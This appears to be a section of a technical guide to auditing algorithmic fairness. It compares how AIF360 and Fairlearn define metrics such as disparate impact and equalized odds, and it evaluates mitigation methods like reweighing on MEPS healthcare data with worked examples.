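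AIF360 also has `average_abs_odds_difference`, which averages the absolute values of the two gaps and gives 0.175 for this model. Its `equalized_odds_difference` takes the larger gap and gives 0.20. A user who knows only the metric from IBM's original experiments will not see either result.

### The same model in Fairlearn

Fairlearn combines the gaps in TPR and FPR differently. Its `equalized_odds_difference` returns the larger gap by default (`agg='worst_case'`), or the average of the two with `agg='mean'`. Both options use absolute gaps, so gaps with opposite signs don't cancel. By default, the function measures each gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates (`method='between_groups'`).

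| Comparison | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, as a difference | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| Selection rates, as a ratio | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| True positive rates | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| TPR and FPR together | −0.025 (average odds difference) | 0.20 (equalized odds difference) |
| Precision | −0.49 | 0.49 |

Fairlearn has a named function for every row except the last, for which the auditor needs `MetricFrame`.

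AIF360 and Fairlearn both compute a ratio of selection rates. AIF360 divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, while Fairlearn divides the smallest rate by the largest, so its ratio never exceeds 1. With Fairlearn, a user can detect a disadvantage to either group by testing whether the ratio falls below a limit. With AIF360, they also need an upper limit to detect a disadvantage to the privileged group.

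Fairlearn's figures, such as a ratio of 0.89, don't show which group the model selected more often, so the auditor has to read the table of rates by group. The sign of AIF360's figure does show this, but only relative to the group that someone declared privileged. Majumder and colleagues list men as the privileged group in COMPAS, while AIF360's loader lists women, so the same gap would have opposite signs under the two definitions.

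Fairlearn's `agg` argument came out of the thread *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, where a contributor proposed adding average odds, partly because AIF360 had made it familiar. One maintainer objected that a very low false positive rate could offset a very high false negative rate, and said they would generally advise people to compute the two separately. Another pointed out that AIF360 lets positive and negative differences cancel. The maintainers kept the larger gap as the default and added the average as an option.

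Other libraries use further variants. *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for a library from the financial company Fidelity, defines "average odds" as the FPR of group 1 minus that of group 2, plus the TPR of group 2 minus that of group 1, all divided by two. The invented model scores +0.175 if the unprivileged patients are group 1 and −0.175 if they are group 2. This formula can also miss disparities, because its terms cancel when one group has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR. According to tidymodels' *Equalized odds*, the R package `yardstick` reports the largest gap, so it would give 0.20.

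An audit that reports "average odds: 0.02" is therefore incomplete unless it also reports the library, its version and the function used. The simplest safeguard is to publish the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group, so that readers can calculate any of these variants.

Survey weights can also make the toolkits disagree. AIF360's metrics apply the dataset's weights automatically, while Fairlearn's functions use weights only if the user passes them as `sample_weight`. On MEPS, an auditor who gives Fairlearn only the labels, predictions and race would get unweighted results.

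### More than two groups

Suppose the 400 unprivileged patients belong to two groups of 200, and the model selects 42% of one and 14% of the other. AIF360's standard comparison still pools them and reports a difference of +0.03 and a ratio of 1.12. Fairlearn's demographic parity difference (the gap in selection rates) becomes 0.28, and its ratio becomes 0.33.

In this case the largest gap is between two unprivileged groups. An AIF360 user who compared each group with the privileged group would find +0.17 and −0.11, and would need a third comparison to find the gap of 0.28. A regulator who asks whether any group does worse than white patients needs the comparisons with the privileged group, while an insurer looking for the largest disparity between any two groups needs Fairlearn's figure.

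Fairlearn's summary also doesn't show which groups it compared. For the equalized odds difference, the gap in TPR may come from one pair of groups and the gap in FPR from another. Setting `method='to_overall'` instead compares each group with the whole population and returns the largest absolute difference. On the two-group version of the invented model, this reduces the equalized odds difference from 0.20 to 0.15, because each group is part of the population it is compared with.

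The largest gap between groups tends to grow as an auditor adds groups, even if the model treats everyone alike, because small groups have more extreme rates by chance. An example in Fairlearn's documentation happens to show this. It has 18 invented people in three groups and an equalized odds difference of 1.0, the worst possible value. That value comes from only three people, all with negative labels. Two are the only people with negative labels in their group, and the model flagged both. The third is the only one in another group, and the model did not flag that person.

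### Empty groups and missing labels

A finer split can also produce an empty group. AIF360 computes the base rate by dividing the number of favourable labels by the number of people in the group, so for an empty group it divides zero by zero. A simple mistake can cause this, such as defining the unprivileged group as race code 2 when the loader has already recoded race as 0 and 1. The auditor gets no usable number, which is at least a sign that something is wrong.

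Fairlearn puts "not a number" in the table for any combination of attributes that doesn't occur in the data. Python's usual table tools skip these entries when finding the highest and lowest values, so the summary can omit a combination without showing it. An auditor who groups people by race, sex and age together should check how many people are in each row before reading the largest gap.

A group may also have members but no heavy users, so its true positive rate is undefined. A library that replaces the missing rate with 0 would make this group look like the worst served. Before relying on an equal opportunity or equalized odds figure, the auditor should check how the installed version handles such groups, or report a minimum number of positive cases per group.

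Ratios have a similar problem when the privileged group's rate is zero. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) adds a rule that counts two zero rates as equal.

### Differences against ratios

Yeh and colleagues show that the difference and ratio versions of a metric convey different information. O'Reilly's chapter says they "essentially convey the same information" and advises users to choose whichever readers find more comfortable. If a model wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as high risk, the difference is one percentage point, which looks negligible. The ratio of the white rate to the Black rate is 0.5, meaning a Black defendant is twice as likely to be wrongly labelled.

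They express the relationship in one line. Let *d* be the absolute difference between two groups' rates, and let *r* be one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger. Then

*r* = *d* / (the larger rate).

A rate cannot exceed 1, so *r* is always at least as large as *d*. A model that meets a limit on *r* therefore meets the same limit on *d*, but a model that meets it on *d* may exceed it on *r*. For the invented model's false positive rates, *d* is 0.15 and *r* is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6.

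To see how far the difference and the ratio can diverge in practice, the researchers drew 1.5 million random models for each combination of dataset and metric, using COMPAS and a dataset of political statements. The two measures tracked each other closely for overall accuracy, but for false positive and false negative rates, models with the same difference could have a wide range of ratios. The researchers recommend using the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference, and ideally reporting both. When they asked five sets of authors why they had used the difference, all answered that earlier papers had done so.

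One weakness of ratios is that they depend on whether one counts successes or failures. If a model finds 99% of heavy users in one group and 98% in another, the ratio of true positive rates is 0.99, while the ratio of false negative rates is 0.5. The difference is one percentage point in both cases. Ratios of rare events are also unstable, since rates of 2% and 1% in groups of a hundred represent only two people and one. An auditor who prefers ratios should decide beforehand which outcome is the harm and report the ratio for that outcome.

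### Metrics for individuals

The group metrics above would not change if the model swapped its decisions between two patients in the same group with the same recorded outcome. AIF360's two main metrics for individual treatment are calculated person by person.

Consistency measures whether people with similar records get the same decision. With *n* people and *k* nearest neighbours for each,

consistency = 1 − (1/*n*) × the sum over all people of | own label − average label of the *k* neighbours |.

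A score of 1 means that everyone has the same label as their neighbours. With the default *k* of five, a flagged patient with three flagged neighbours contributes |1 − 0.6| = 0.4 to the sum. The eight counts in the invented example are not enough to calculate the metric, because it depends on each patient's features.

AIF360 measures distance over every column in the feature table, without rescaling, and this affects the score. In the prepared MEPS data, most columns are yes-or-no answers but age is in years, so a nine-year age difference outweighs different answers on all 36 of the characteristics that AIF360 expands into yes-or-no columns. Two patients of the same age count as similar even if one has several chronic diseases and the other has none.

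The code also searches for each person's neighbours in a table that includes that person. People are normally their own nearest neighbour, so the default compares them with only four others and the score is slightly higher.

The result also depends on the metric object. `ClassificationMetric` takes both the recorded labels and the predictions, but it inherits its consistency function from the class for single datasets, which uses the labels in the first dataset, the recorded ones. To measure the model's consistency, the auditor has to pass the predictions alone to `BinaryLabelDatasetMetric`.

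Readers who calculate the score by hand could get the wrong result from an older version of AIF360's documentation. Its formula subtracts the sum of the neighbours' labels, rather than their average, from a person's label. If the model gave every patient a place, that formula would produce 0.2 even though everyone was treated the same. The current documentation has the correct formula, and the code calculated the average even when its description was wrong.

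*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses the same idea but leaves out the "1 −", so a smaller value is fairer. It also cites Waller and colleagues (2025), who raised the concerns that averaging over everyone can hide unfair treatment of particular people and that the result is sensitive to how one measures distance. Both concerns apply to AIF360's version. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), a research survey, found that group metrics dominate, while studies apply individual fairness metrics inconsistently and have no clear favourite among them.

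The Theil index, borrowed from the study of income inequality, measures how unevenly the model's mistakes distribute benefits. AIF360 gives each person a benefit *b* equal to their predicted label minus their true label plus 1. A correct decision gives 1, an undeserved place gives 2 and a missed place gives 0. With μ as the average benefit,

Theil index = (1/*n*) × the sum over all people of (*b*/μ) × ln(*b*/μ),

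where people with a benefit of 0 add nothing. The index is 0 if everyone has the same benefit. In the invented example, 798 patients have a benefit of 1, 133 have 2 and 69 have 0, so μ is 1.064 and the index is 0.11.

AIF360 can also compute the part of this inequality that lies between the two groups, by replacing each person's benefit with their group's average. The averages are 1.16 for the unprivileged group and 1.00 for the privileged group, which gives a between-group index of only 0.003. The unprivileged group is slightly ahead because its false positives count as gains.

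The same feature can make an indiscriminate model look fairer. If the model gave all 1,000 patients a place, the Theil index would fall from 0.11 to 0.03, because most of them would receive the same undeserved benefit. An auditor should therefore read the index alongside a measure of accuracy, and avoid it where a false positive harms the person.

The documentation has changed its definition of the coefficient of variation, which is related to the Theil index. An earlier version defines it as twice the square root of an entropy index, which gives 0.59 for the invented model. The current version uses the square root of twice the index, which gives 0.42 and matches the usual statistical definition. Majumder and colleagues' study lists the older formula.

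### Which question each metric answers

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the group metrics into three families. Independence requires that predictions do not depend on the protected attribute. Separation requires this among people with the same true outcome. Sufficiency requires that true outcomes do not depend on the protected attribute among people with the same prediction.

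| Metric | Question about the care programme | Does it need trustworthy labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference, disparate impact ratio (independence) | Does the model offer places to both groups at the same rate? | No, if computed on predictions |
| Equal opportunity difference (part of separation) | Of the patients who need a place, does it find the same share in each group? | Yes, for patients recorded as needing one |
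| Average odds difference, equalized odds difference (separation) | Does it also give unneeded places at the same rate? | Yes, for everyone |
| Predictive parity (sufficiency) | When it offers a place, is it right equally often? | Yes, for patients it flags |
| Consistency of predictions | Do patients with similar records get the same decision? | No, but it needs trustworthy features and a sensible distance |
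| Theil index | How unevenly do its mistakes spread benefits across patients? | Yes, for everyone |

A selection rate computed from recorded outcomes, as in the MEPS ratios, is different because it measures the labels themselves.

Biased records can hide a gap, as in the earlier care figures, or exaggerate one. Suppose that 40 of the 88 false positives in the unprivileged group really needed care but saw a doctor too rarely to count as heavy users. The group then has 88 patients in need, and the model found 64 of them (73%). The equal opportunity difference moves from −0.20 to +0.03, and the precision gap shrinks from −0.49 to −0.13.

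Missing cases don't always have this effect. If the model had flagged only 20 of those 40 patients, it would have found half of the unrecorded cases as well as half of the recorded ones, and the TPR would have stayed at 0.50. The effect depends on whether the model flags unrecorded cases at a different rate from recorded ones, which a toolkit has no data to check.

O'Reilly's chapter links the choice of metric to two worldviews. It recommends statistical parity or disparate impact for people who believe that groups have equal underlying need, whatever the records show (WAE, "we're all equal"), and metrics based on equalized odds for people who trust the records (WYSIWYG, "what you see is what you get"). It places the remaining error-rate metrics between the two.

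Fairlearn's guidance also bases the choice of metric on how much harm errors do. It suggests equalized odds when false and true positives matter about equally, and equal opportunity when a missed case does much more harm than an unnecessary offer. Equal opportunity therefore suits a care programme with spare places. If places are scarce, giving one to a patient who doesn't need it takes it from one who does, so false positives matter as well.

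A selection gap can also change when the auditor looks within smaller units. Fairlearn's documentation gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men were more likely than women to get in overall. Women had applied more often to departments that were harder to enter, and only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, while six showed bias against men. `MetricFrame` lets auditors make comparisons within such units by setting "control features". If the insurer ran the programme at several clinics, it could declare the clinic as a control feature and get a separate racial gap for each. This is useful only if the control is legitimate. If the insurer had placed better-funded clinics in white neighbourhoods, comparing patients within clinics would hide the disparity.

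### Definitions that software can share

Libraries still differ partly because each defines its metrics in its own code and documentation. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, argue that AIF360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool focus on computing fairness measures and neglect defining and analysing them. They propose a common structure called the AR metamodel, after its two main elements, agents and resources.

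A fairness scenario in this structure consists of a set of agents, a set of resources, and the attributes of both. An outcome is a list of pairs showing which agent receives which resource. A fairness measure is a function that takes an outcome and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is fair.

The invented model fits this easily. The agents are the 1,000 patients, and the resource is a place in the programme. Each patient's attributes are their group and their record of heavy use, and the outcome is the set of 262 pairs that each give a patient a place.

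Mendez and Kampik's example measure of group fairness treats two selection rates as equal if their difference, divided by the larger rate, is below 0.01. For the invented model this is 0.03 / 0.28, or about 0.11, so the measure returns 0, meaning unfair. AIF360 reports +0.03 and Fairlearn 0.89, leaving the reader to judge whether the model is fair. The 0.01 tolerance is as debatable as any other, but it is written into the definition, so a reviewer can see and change it.

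The same paper uses an example of six loan applicants to show that an outcome can satisfy group fairness but violate individual fairness. Two of the three applicants in each demographic group get a loan, so the groups have equal approval rates. But applicants B and C both have the attribute that is essential for a loan, and only B gets one, which violates individual fairness.

To turn definitions into working software, the researchers use Tiles, an open-source framework of small blocks. Each block carries out one operation and has a label that shows which other blocks it can connect to. Building a metric this way requires stating every step, including what to divide by and whether to take the absolute value. If AIF360 and Fidelity's library had both published "average odds" in this form, readers could have seen the difference without reading any source code.

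*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) extends the work with proofs, more inequality measures (including the Theil index) and a real policy, Australia's Child Care Subsidy. Dividing the scheme's budget equally by family gives about 1,275 Australian dollars per family per month, while dividing it equally by child gives about 896 dollars per child, which suits larger families better. Under the paper's definition of equity, each family instead receives at least what it needs, whatever others get. Anyone defining a measure in the formal notation must say who the agents are, a choice that a toolkit makes when it treats each row of a table as one person.

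The quality of such a definition depends on its inputs. The need function in the subsidy example comes from government rules about income, and in the care programme it would come from the same records of past visits that caused problems before. In the 2025 version, an attribute can describe one agent or one resource but not a pair, so the distance between two patients, which Dwork and colleagues' account of individual fairness requires, would have to be calculated from each patient's attributes.

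## Applying a mitigation algorithm and comparing results before and after

An insurer that finds a gap in its care programme model can try to reduce it with a mitigation algorithm. Running one takes a few lines of code in AIF360 or Fairlearn, but it takes longer to find out which patients gained or lost a place as a result.

### Reweighing

Reweighing gives each training record a weight based on the person's group and label. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe an employment bureau whose records show that companies favoured white men for senior posts. A model trained on those records would reproduce the preference. Reweighing removes the link between group and outcome from the training data without changing any labels.

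Suppose the insurer's training data has the same make-up as the invented test patients: 600 privileged patients, of whom 150 were heavy users of care, and 400 unprivileged patients, of whom 48 were. The base rates are 25% and 12%, and the disparate impact ratio is 0.48. Each record gets the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The top of the fraction is the share of people who would have this group and label if the two were independent, and the bottom is the share who actually do. For unprivileged heavy users, P(group) is 0.4, P(label) is 0.198 and P(group, label) is 0.048, so the weight is 0.4 × 0.198 / 0.048 = 1.65.

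| Group and label | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, favourable | 150 | 0.792 | 118.8 |
| Privileged, unfavourable | 450 | 1.069 | 481.2 |
| Unprivileged, favourable | 48 | 1.650 | 79.2 |
| Unprivileged, unfavourable | 352 | 0.911 | 320.8 |

The weighted base rate is now 118.8 / 600 in the privileged group and 79.2 / 400 in the unprivileged group. Both are 19.8%, so the ratio is 1. The group sizes and the total number of heavy users, 198, are unchanged.

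During training, an error on a record counts in proportion to the record's weight. Missing an unprivileged heavy user now counts about twice as much as missing a privileged one, while wrongly flagging an unprivileged light user counts slightly less than wrongly flagging a privileged one. Both changes push the model towards higher scores for unprivileged patients.

For models that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders suggest resampling. Here the insurer would drop 31 privileged heavy users and 31 unprivileged light users, and duplicate 31 people in each of the other two categories. Uniform sampling picks these people at random, while preferential sampling starts with those closest to the border between a yes and a no. A third method, massaging, changes some of the labels.

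AIF360's reweighing code multiplies any weights the dataset already has, so on MEPS it balances the survey-weighted population, not the raw count of respondents. It also pools everyone in the unprivileged group. Suppose the 400 unprivileged patients belong to two groups of 200, with 36 heavy users in one and 12 in the other. Reweighing raises their base rates from 18% and 6% to 28.4% and 10.4%. The gap between the two groups grows from 12 to 18 percentage points, although the pooled ratio is exactly 1.

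Kamiran and Calders applied their methods only to training data and tested every model on unmodified records. An auditor should do the same. If the auditor also reweighs the test set, AIF360's metrics will use the new weights, and the results will no longer describe the real patients.

### How the other algorithms work

**The disparate impact remover** also acts before training, but it edits the inputs. Bellamy and colleagues describe it as changing feature values while preserving each person's rank within their group. For example, two patients whose health scores are at the 90th percentile of their respective groups would get the same edited score. This makes it harder for a model to infer group membership from the score. It is risky for a care programme because, if one group really is sicker, the edited scores will make it look as healthy as the other.

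**The prejudice remover** adds a penalty to the error that a model minimises during training. The penalty grows as the predictions depend more on the protected attribute, and the user sets its strength with a number called eta.

**Adversarial debiasing** trains two models together. The first predicts heavy use, and the second, the adversary, predicts each patient's group from the first model's prediction. Training penalises the first model when the adversary succeeds, so it learns to make predictions that reveal little about the group.

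**Fairlearn's reductions**, exponentiated gradient and grid search, turn a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems. In simplified form, each round minimises

error + λ × (gap − allowed gap),

where λ is the price of breaking the constraint. If the first model gives too few places to unprivileged patients, exponentiated gradient raises λ and trains again, with new weights and sometimes with changed labels. It ends with a mixture of the models it has trained and picks one at random for each prediction, so two identical patients can get different answers. Grid search tries a range of values for λ and keeps a single model.

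Equalized odds post-processing leaves the model unchanged and randomly flips some of its yes-or-no predictions. It solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find how often to flip them so that the false positive and false negative rates each match across groups.

For example, the invented model from the previous section finds 50% of heavy users in the unprivileged group and wrongly flags 25% of light users, compared with 70% and 10% in the privileged group. One solution leaves the unprivileged group's predictions unchanged, withdraws 37.5% of the places the model gave to privileged patients, and gives places to 20.8% of the privileged patients it had passed over. The privileged group's rates then also become 50% and 25%.

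The equalized odds difference falls from 0.20 to 0, but no unprivileged patient gains a place. The model becomes as inaccurate for one group as it was for the other, and the programme needs about 38 extra places. This kind of post-processing uses only the group and the yes-or-no prediction, so it cannot get better at recognising heavy users in the group for which the model was less accurate.

Reject option classification changes predictions near the cut-off in favour of the unprivileged group. If the cut-off is a score of 0.20 and the band extends 0.05 on either side, unprivileged patients need a score of 0.15 to get a place and privileged patients need 0.25. In effect, the algorithm sets a different cut-off for each group. An insurer using it would have to be willing to defend that in public, and in some settings in court.

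### The MEPS tutorial's results

AIF360's tutorial compares two mitigation algorithms on MEPS. It splits panel 19 at random into a training set of 7,915 people, a validation set of 4,749 and a test set of 3,166. It then trains a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Both models give each person a score between 0 and 1.

The tutorial turns scores into predictions by trying 50 cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.50 on the validation set and keeping the one with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Balanced accuracy suits this data better than ordinary accuracy because only about 17% of people are heavy users. A model that flagged nobody would be about 83% accurate, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

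The tutorial next trains both models again on reweighed data and trains a prejudice remover with eta set to 25. Each model gets its own cut-off. The results on the test set were:

| Model | Cut-off | Balanced accuracy | Disparate impact ratio | Average odds difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.19 | 0.776 | 0.43 | −0.206 | −0.223 |
| Random forest | 0.23 | 0.764 | 0.49 | −0.139 | −0.114 |
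| Logistic regression, reweighed | 0.22 | 0.754 | 0.75 | −0.015 | −0.004 |
| Random forest, reweighed | 0.25 | 0.759 | 0.57 | −0.084 | −0.061 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.12 | 0.688 | 0.84 | +0.052 | +0.148 |

Reweighing nearly eliminated the logistic regression's gap in true positive rates, while its balanced accuracy fell by 0.022. The ratio rose from 0.43 to only 0.75, even though the reweighed training data had a ratio of exactly 1. The model still uses age, diagnoses, insurance and other inputs that differ between the groups.

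The random forest improved much less, possibly because a logistic regression has a single coefficient for race, which the new weights can shift for everyone at once, while race is only one of 138 columns the forest's trees can split on. If that is right, an insurer that removed race from the inputs might see a smaller benefit from reweighing than in the tutorial.

The share of each group that the model flags can be calculated from the ratio and the statistical parity difference together, but not from the ratio alone. The original logistic regression flagged about 46% of White people and 19% of everyone else. After reweighing, the figures were 35% and 26%. The rate for White people fell by more than the rate for others rose, and the model still flagged far more people than the 17% who are heavy users. A programme with places for 3% of patients would need a much higher cut-off, and the table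 does not show how the groups would compare at that level.

The prejudice remover has the best ratio in the table. Its average odds difference is only 0.052 because its true positive rate is 14.8 points higher for people outside the White group and its false positive rate is 4.3 points lower, and these gaps partly cancel when averaged. The gap in true positive rates is larger than in the untreated random forest and runs the other way, against White heavy users. The tutorial describes this model as slightly fairer than the reweighed logistic regression but much less accurate. It is fairer by the ratio, but not by either error-based metric. The tutorial tried only one value of eta, so a weaker penalty might have done better.

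All of these figures come from one random split, and some of them are noisy. The original logistic regression had an equal opportunity difference of −0.161 on the validation set and −0.223 on the test set, although both sets are random parts of the same panel and the model and cut-off were the same. A change of 0.06 after applying a correction therefore might not be due to the correction.

### Testing the corrected model on other panels

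The tutorial chooses the reweighed logistic regression and tests it on panels 20 and 21 without retraining, to simulate deployment. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.754 to 0.731 on panel 20 and 0.738 on panel 21. The gap in true positive rates stayed small, at +0.030 and −0.004 respectively. This is good evidence that the correction was not a chance result on one test set.

The disparate impact ratio was 0.81 on panel 20 and 0.74 on panel 21. The tutorial treats this fall as drift, a change in the model's behaviour over time, and trains a new model on panel 20. The new model has a ratio of 0.83 on panel 21, with almost the same balanced accuracy.

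The change could also reflect differences between samples rather than drift. The first model's ratio on its own test set was 0.75, so panel 21 looks like a return to the starting point and panel 20 like the exception. Panel 20's recorded labels were also more equal to begin with. A team that retrains whenever a ratio moves by 0.06 may be responding to such differences. The tutorial also never tests the uncorrected model on the later panels, which would be a useful comparison.

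### Reweighing and the health gap

The tutorial measures success against the label. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy also looked at how ill the selected people were. They used the two-year MEPS files, kept only non-Hispanic white and Black people, and used logistic regression to predict who would be in the top 10% for spending in the second year, based on first-year health and demographics. They left out earlier spending, income and employment. They trained the model on panel 19 and tested it on panel 20.

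They then flagged the 10% of people with the highest scores, so the number of places stayed the same before and after the correction. This method is closer to how a care programme works than the tutorial's cut-offs are. Reweighing raised the share of Black people flagged from 6.8% to 11% and lowered the share of white people flagged from 10.7% to 9.9%. Balanced accuracy, measured at a separately chosen cut-off, fell from just under 73% to a little over 71%.

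The table shows averages for the people flagged. The two health ratings come from the respondents and run from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor).

| | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority conditions, such as diabetes or cancer | 4.89 | 5.18 | 4.96 | 4.84 |
| Physical health rating | 3.55 | 3.90 | 3.58 | 3.62 |
| Mental health rating | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.57 | 2.76 |
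| Emergency visits in the second year | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Nights in hospital in the second year | 1.32 | 2.58 | 1.41 | 2.33 |
| Spending in the second year | $17,800 | $16,200 | $18,400 | $16,200 |

Before the correction, Black people had to be sicker than white people to be flagged. After it, the gap in physical health ratings fell from 0.35 to 0.04, the gap in emergency visits fell from 0.20 to 0.05, and the gap in the number of conditions reversed slightly. One would expect these changes when Black people get more places, because the extra places go to people further down the list, who are less ill on average.

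The gap in hospital nights barely narrowed. Black people who were flagged still spent an average of 2.33 nights in hospital, compared with 1.41 for white people. These figures have no confidence intervals, and a few long stays can greatly change an average like this.

Reweighing also left the label unchanged, so within each racial group the model still ranks people by expected spending instead of illness. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy say that measures of health would be preferable to spending, but they defend the correction because many organisations will keep using spending anyway. Reweighing is a clear improvement for an insurer in that position, but an insurer that can change the label should do that first.

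### Who gains and who loses

A smaller gap between groups can come from raising one group's results, lowering the other's, or both. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured these changes for eight mitigation methods on five datasets, including MEPS. They ran each method 20 times on 32 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and model type, and counted the statistically significant changes.

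Reweighing lowered the privileged group's selection rate in 22 of the 32 combinations and never raised it. It raised the unprivileged group's rate in 21 and never lowered it. On average, the privileged rate fell from 48.9% to 44.6% and the unprivileged rate rose from 34.8% to 38.5%. Adversarial debiasing reduced the gap mainly by lowering the privileged rate, which fell by 2.6 percentage points, while the unprivileged rate rose by only 0.6.

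The selection rate alone is a poor guide to benefit. Equalized odds post-processing raised the unprivileged group's selection rate in 22 combinations but its true positive rate in only 14. The group's average false positive rate rose from 22.9% to 28.7%, so many of the additional favourable outcomes went to people whose recorded outcome was unfavourable. Reweighing raised the true positive rate by more and the false positive rate by less.

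Chen and colleagues call the overall pattern zero-sum and contrast it with earlier studies of image and text models, where corrections often made results worse for every group. They worry that people who see fairness as a loss for their own group will resist it. As an alternative, they applied one of the newer methods only to the unprivileged groups. The privileged groups' results stayed the same, and the overall selection rate averaged only 0.01 higher than when they applied the method to everyone.

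A lender that can make more loans might find this method attractive. A care programme with a fixed number of places cannot use it as it stands, because any extra places for unprivileged patients would have to be taken from other patients. The method also applies a correction for some racial groups and not others, which may be harder to justify legally than weights that affect only training.

### Which algorithm to prefer

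Bellamy and colleagues ran the first broad comparison with AIF360 in 2018. They tested all nine original algorithms on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS with up to three types of model, and repeated each test on 25 random splits. Reweighing and optimized preprocessing, which edits both features and labels, improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification improved fairness a lot but significantly reduced accuracy. The two post-processing methods based on equalized odds had little effect.

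The 2018 AIF360 paper concluded that reweighing or optimized preprocessing is a good option when the data can be modified. For people who only have access to a finished model, it suggested reject option classification, which it called decent on average but brittle. This advice is still widely repeated, but it comes from three small and flawed datasets, and two of the algorithms ran on differently processed data. The paper's own results also showed that fairness metrics varied much more between random splits than accuracy did, especially on German Credit.

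Simson and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale with FairGround, their collection of 44 datasets. They ran seven algorithms, mostly from AIF360's original list, and an uncorrected logistic regression on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attributes, with five random splits for each, producing 5,440 models.

A large share of the changes in accuracy and fairness after correction were no bigger than 0.01. Where a correction did have an effect, better fairness often came with worse predictions. The ranking of the algorithms changed from one combination to the next, and none was consistently best. Adversarial debiasing, grid search, and learning fair representations, which replaces each record with a coded version that hides the person's group, tended to rank well. However, learning fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial debiasing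 often greatly reduced accuracy.

The choice of datasets affected which algorithms looked useful. One algorithm designed to protect many overlapping subgroups was never the best on either fairness metric for Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, but it was the best on some datasets in the full collection. Simson and colleagues also looked for features of the data that predict how well a mitigation algorithm will work. The most consistent predictor was how easily a model can predict the protected attribute from the other columns. Differences in base rates mattered for some algorithms but hardly at all for others.

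Simson and colleagues' experiment is of limited use for choosing a mitigation algorithm. It omits reweighing, so it does not test the 2018 recommendation, and it uses default data preparation and binary groups throughout. Its formula for equalized odds difference measures only the gap in true positive rates. The researchers present the results as illustrations of what the collection can do, and the instability of those results matters most for an auditor.

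A newer benchmark, *Where to Intervene?* (2026), gives pre-processing more support for synthetic records, which a program generates from real ones with added random noise to protect privacy. The noise can widen gaps between groups. Pre-processing methods, including reweighing, removed much of both the added disparity and the original one, which could matter to a hospital that shares only synthetic data.

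Post-processing appeals to teams that cannot retrain a model, but it can widen the gap between groups. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's `ThresholdOptimizer`, which sets separate cut-offs for each group, on eight evaluations. In one, on MEPS panel 19, constraining selection rates reduced the gap between racial groups from 0.069 to 0.013 for a logistic regression but increased it from 0.089 to 0.253 for a random forest.

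The cause was that Narla set the cut-offs using the training data. The random forest had almost memorised those records, with 99.6% accuracy on them, so its scores for them were a poor guide to its scores for new people. When Narla set the cut-offs using records not used to train the forest, the gap fell from 0.086 to 0.037. Fairlearn's documented examples also use the training data, so users who copy them could have the same problem.

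Narla also found that identical runs gave different results until the code passed a `random_state` value to `predict`, because `ThresholdOptimizer` sometimes chooses between two cut-offs at random. An insurer would need to keep this value fixed to be able to explain a decision afterwards.

Across all the evaluations, the correction reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 where it began below 0.05. Four of the five failures on large gaps disappeared when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set, and the fifth disappeared when the cut-offs were set on unseen records. So the method usually works on a large gap that the auditor has measured properly. On a small gap, it is more likely to add noise than to improve fairness, although four cases are too few to settle that.

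Narla's untreated logistic regression had a gap of 0.069 on MEPS, compared with 0.261 for the one in AIF360's tutorial. The main reason is probably that Narla used the default cut-off of 0.5, which flags far fewer people than the tutorial's 0.19. Part of any before-and-after difference can therefore come from moving the cut-off. In Narla's lending data, the correction brought the ratio between the poorest and richest borrowers from 2.78 to 0.97, but the model then predicted that about 40% of borrowers in every income band would default, when the actual rate was 20%. Some of that increase came from switching to cut-offs that maximise balanced accuracy, and Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the effect of the cut-offs from that of the correction.

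Corrections can also miss harms that the chosen metric does not cover. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) examines recourse, the changes a rejected applicant would have to make to be approved, such as paying off some debt. On credit datasets, reweighing and uniform resampling affected the usual fairness metrics, but the gains did not reliably make recourse more equal. Preferential resampling, which concentrates on people near the decision boundary, did better on both. This makes sense because a small change in circumstances alters the decision for these people.

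For the care programme, reweighing is a reasonable first method to try if the insurer trains its own model. It is simple enough to check by hand, it requires each patient's race only for training, and it has worked on MEPS in two studies. However, both studies used race as a model input, so an insurer that cannot do this has to test reweighing on a model without it.

For a fair comparison, the insurer should also rank patients by each model's scores, fill the same number of places from each ranking, and count how many people in each group gained or lost a place. It should repeat this over many random splits, using the same splits for every model, and look at the spread of the differences. If changing the original model's cut-off closes the gap as well as the algorithm does, the insurer has a simpler correction that is easier to explain.

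## Judging whether a result counts as unfair

Each metric has a value that means perfect equality, such as 1 for the disparate impact ratio (DI), but real models almost never reach it, so an auditor has to decide how large a gap matters. In AIF360's MEPS tutorial, 1 − min(DI, 1/DI) should be below 0.2, which allows any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. Taking the smaller of the ratio and its inverse catches a disadvantage to either group.

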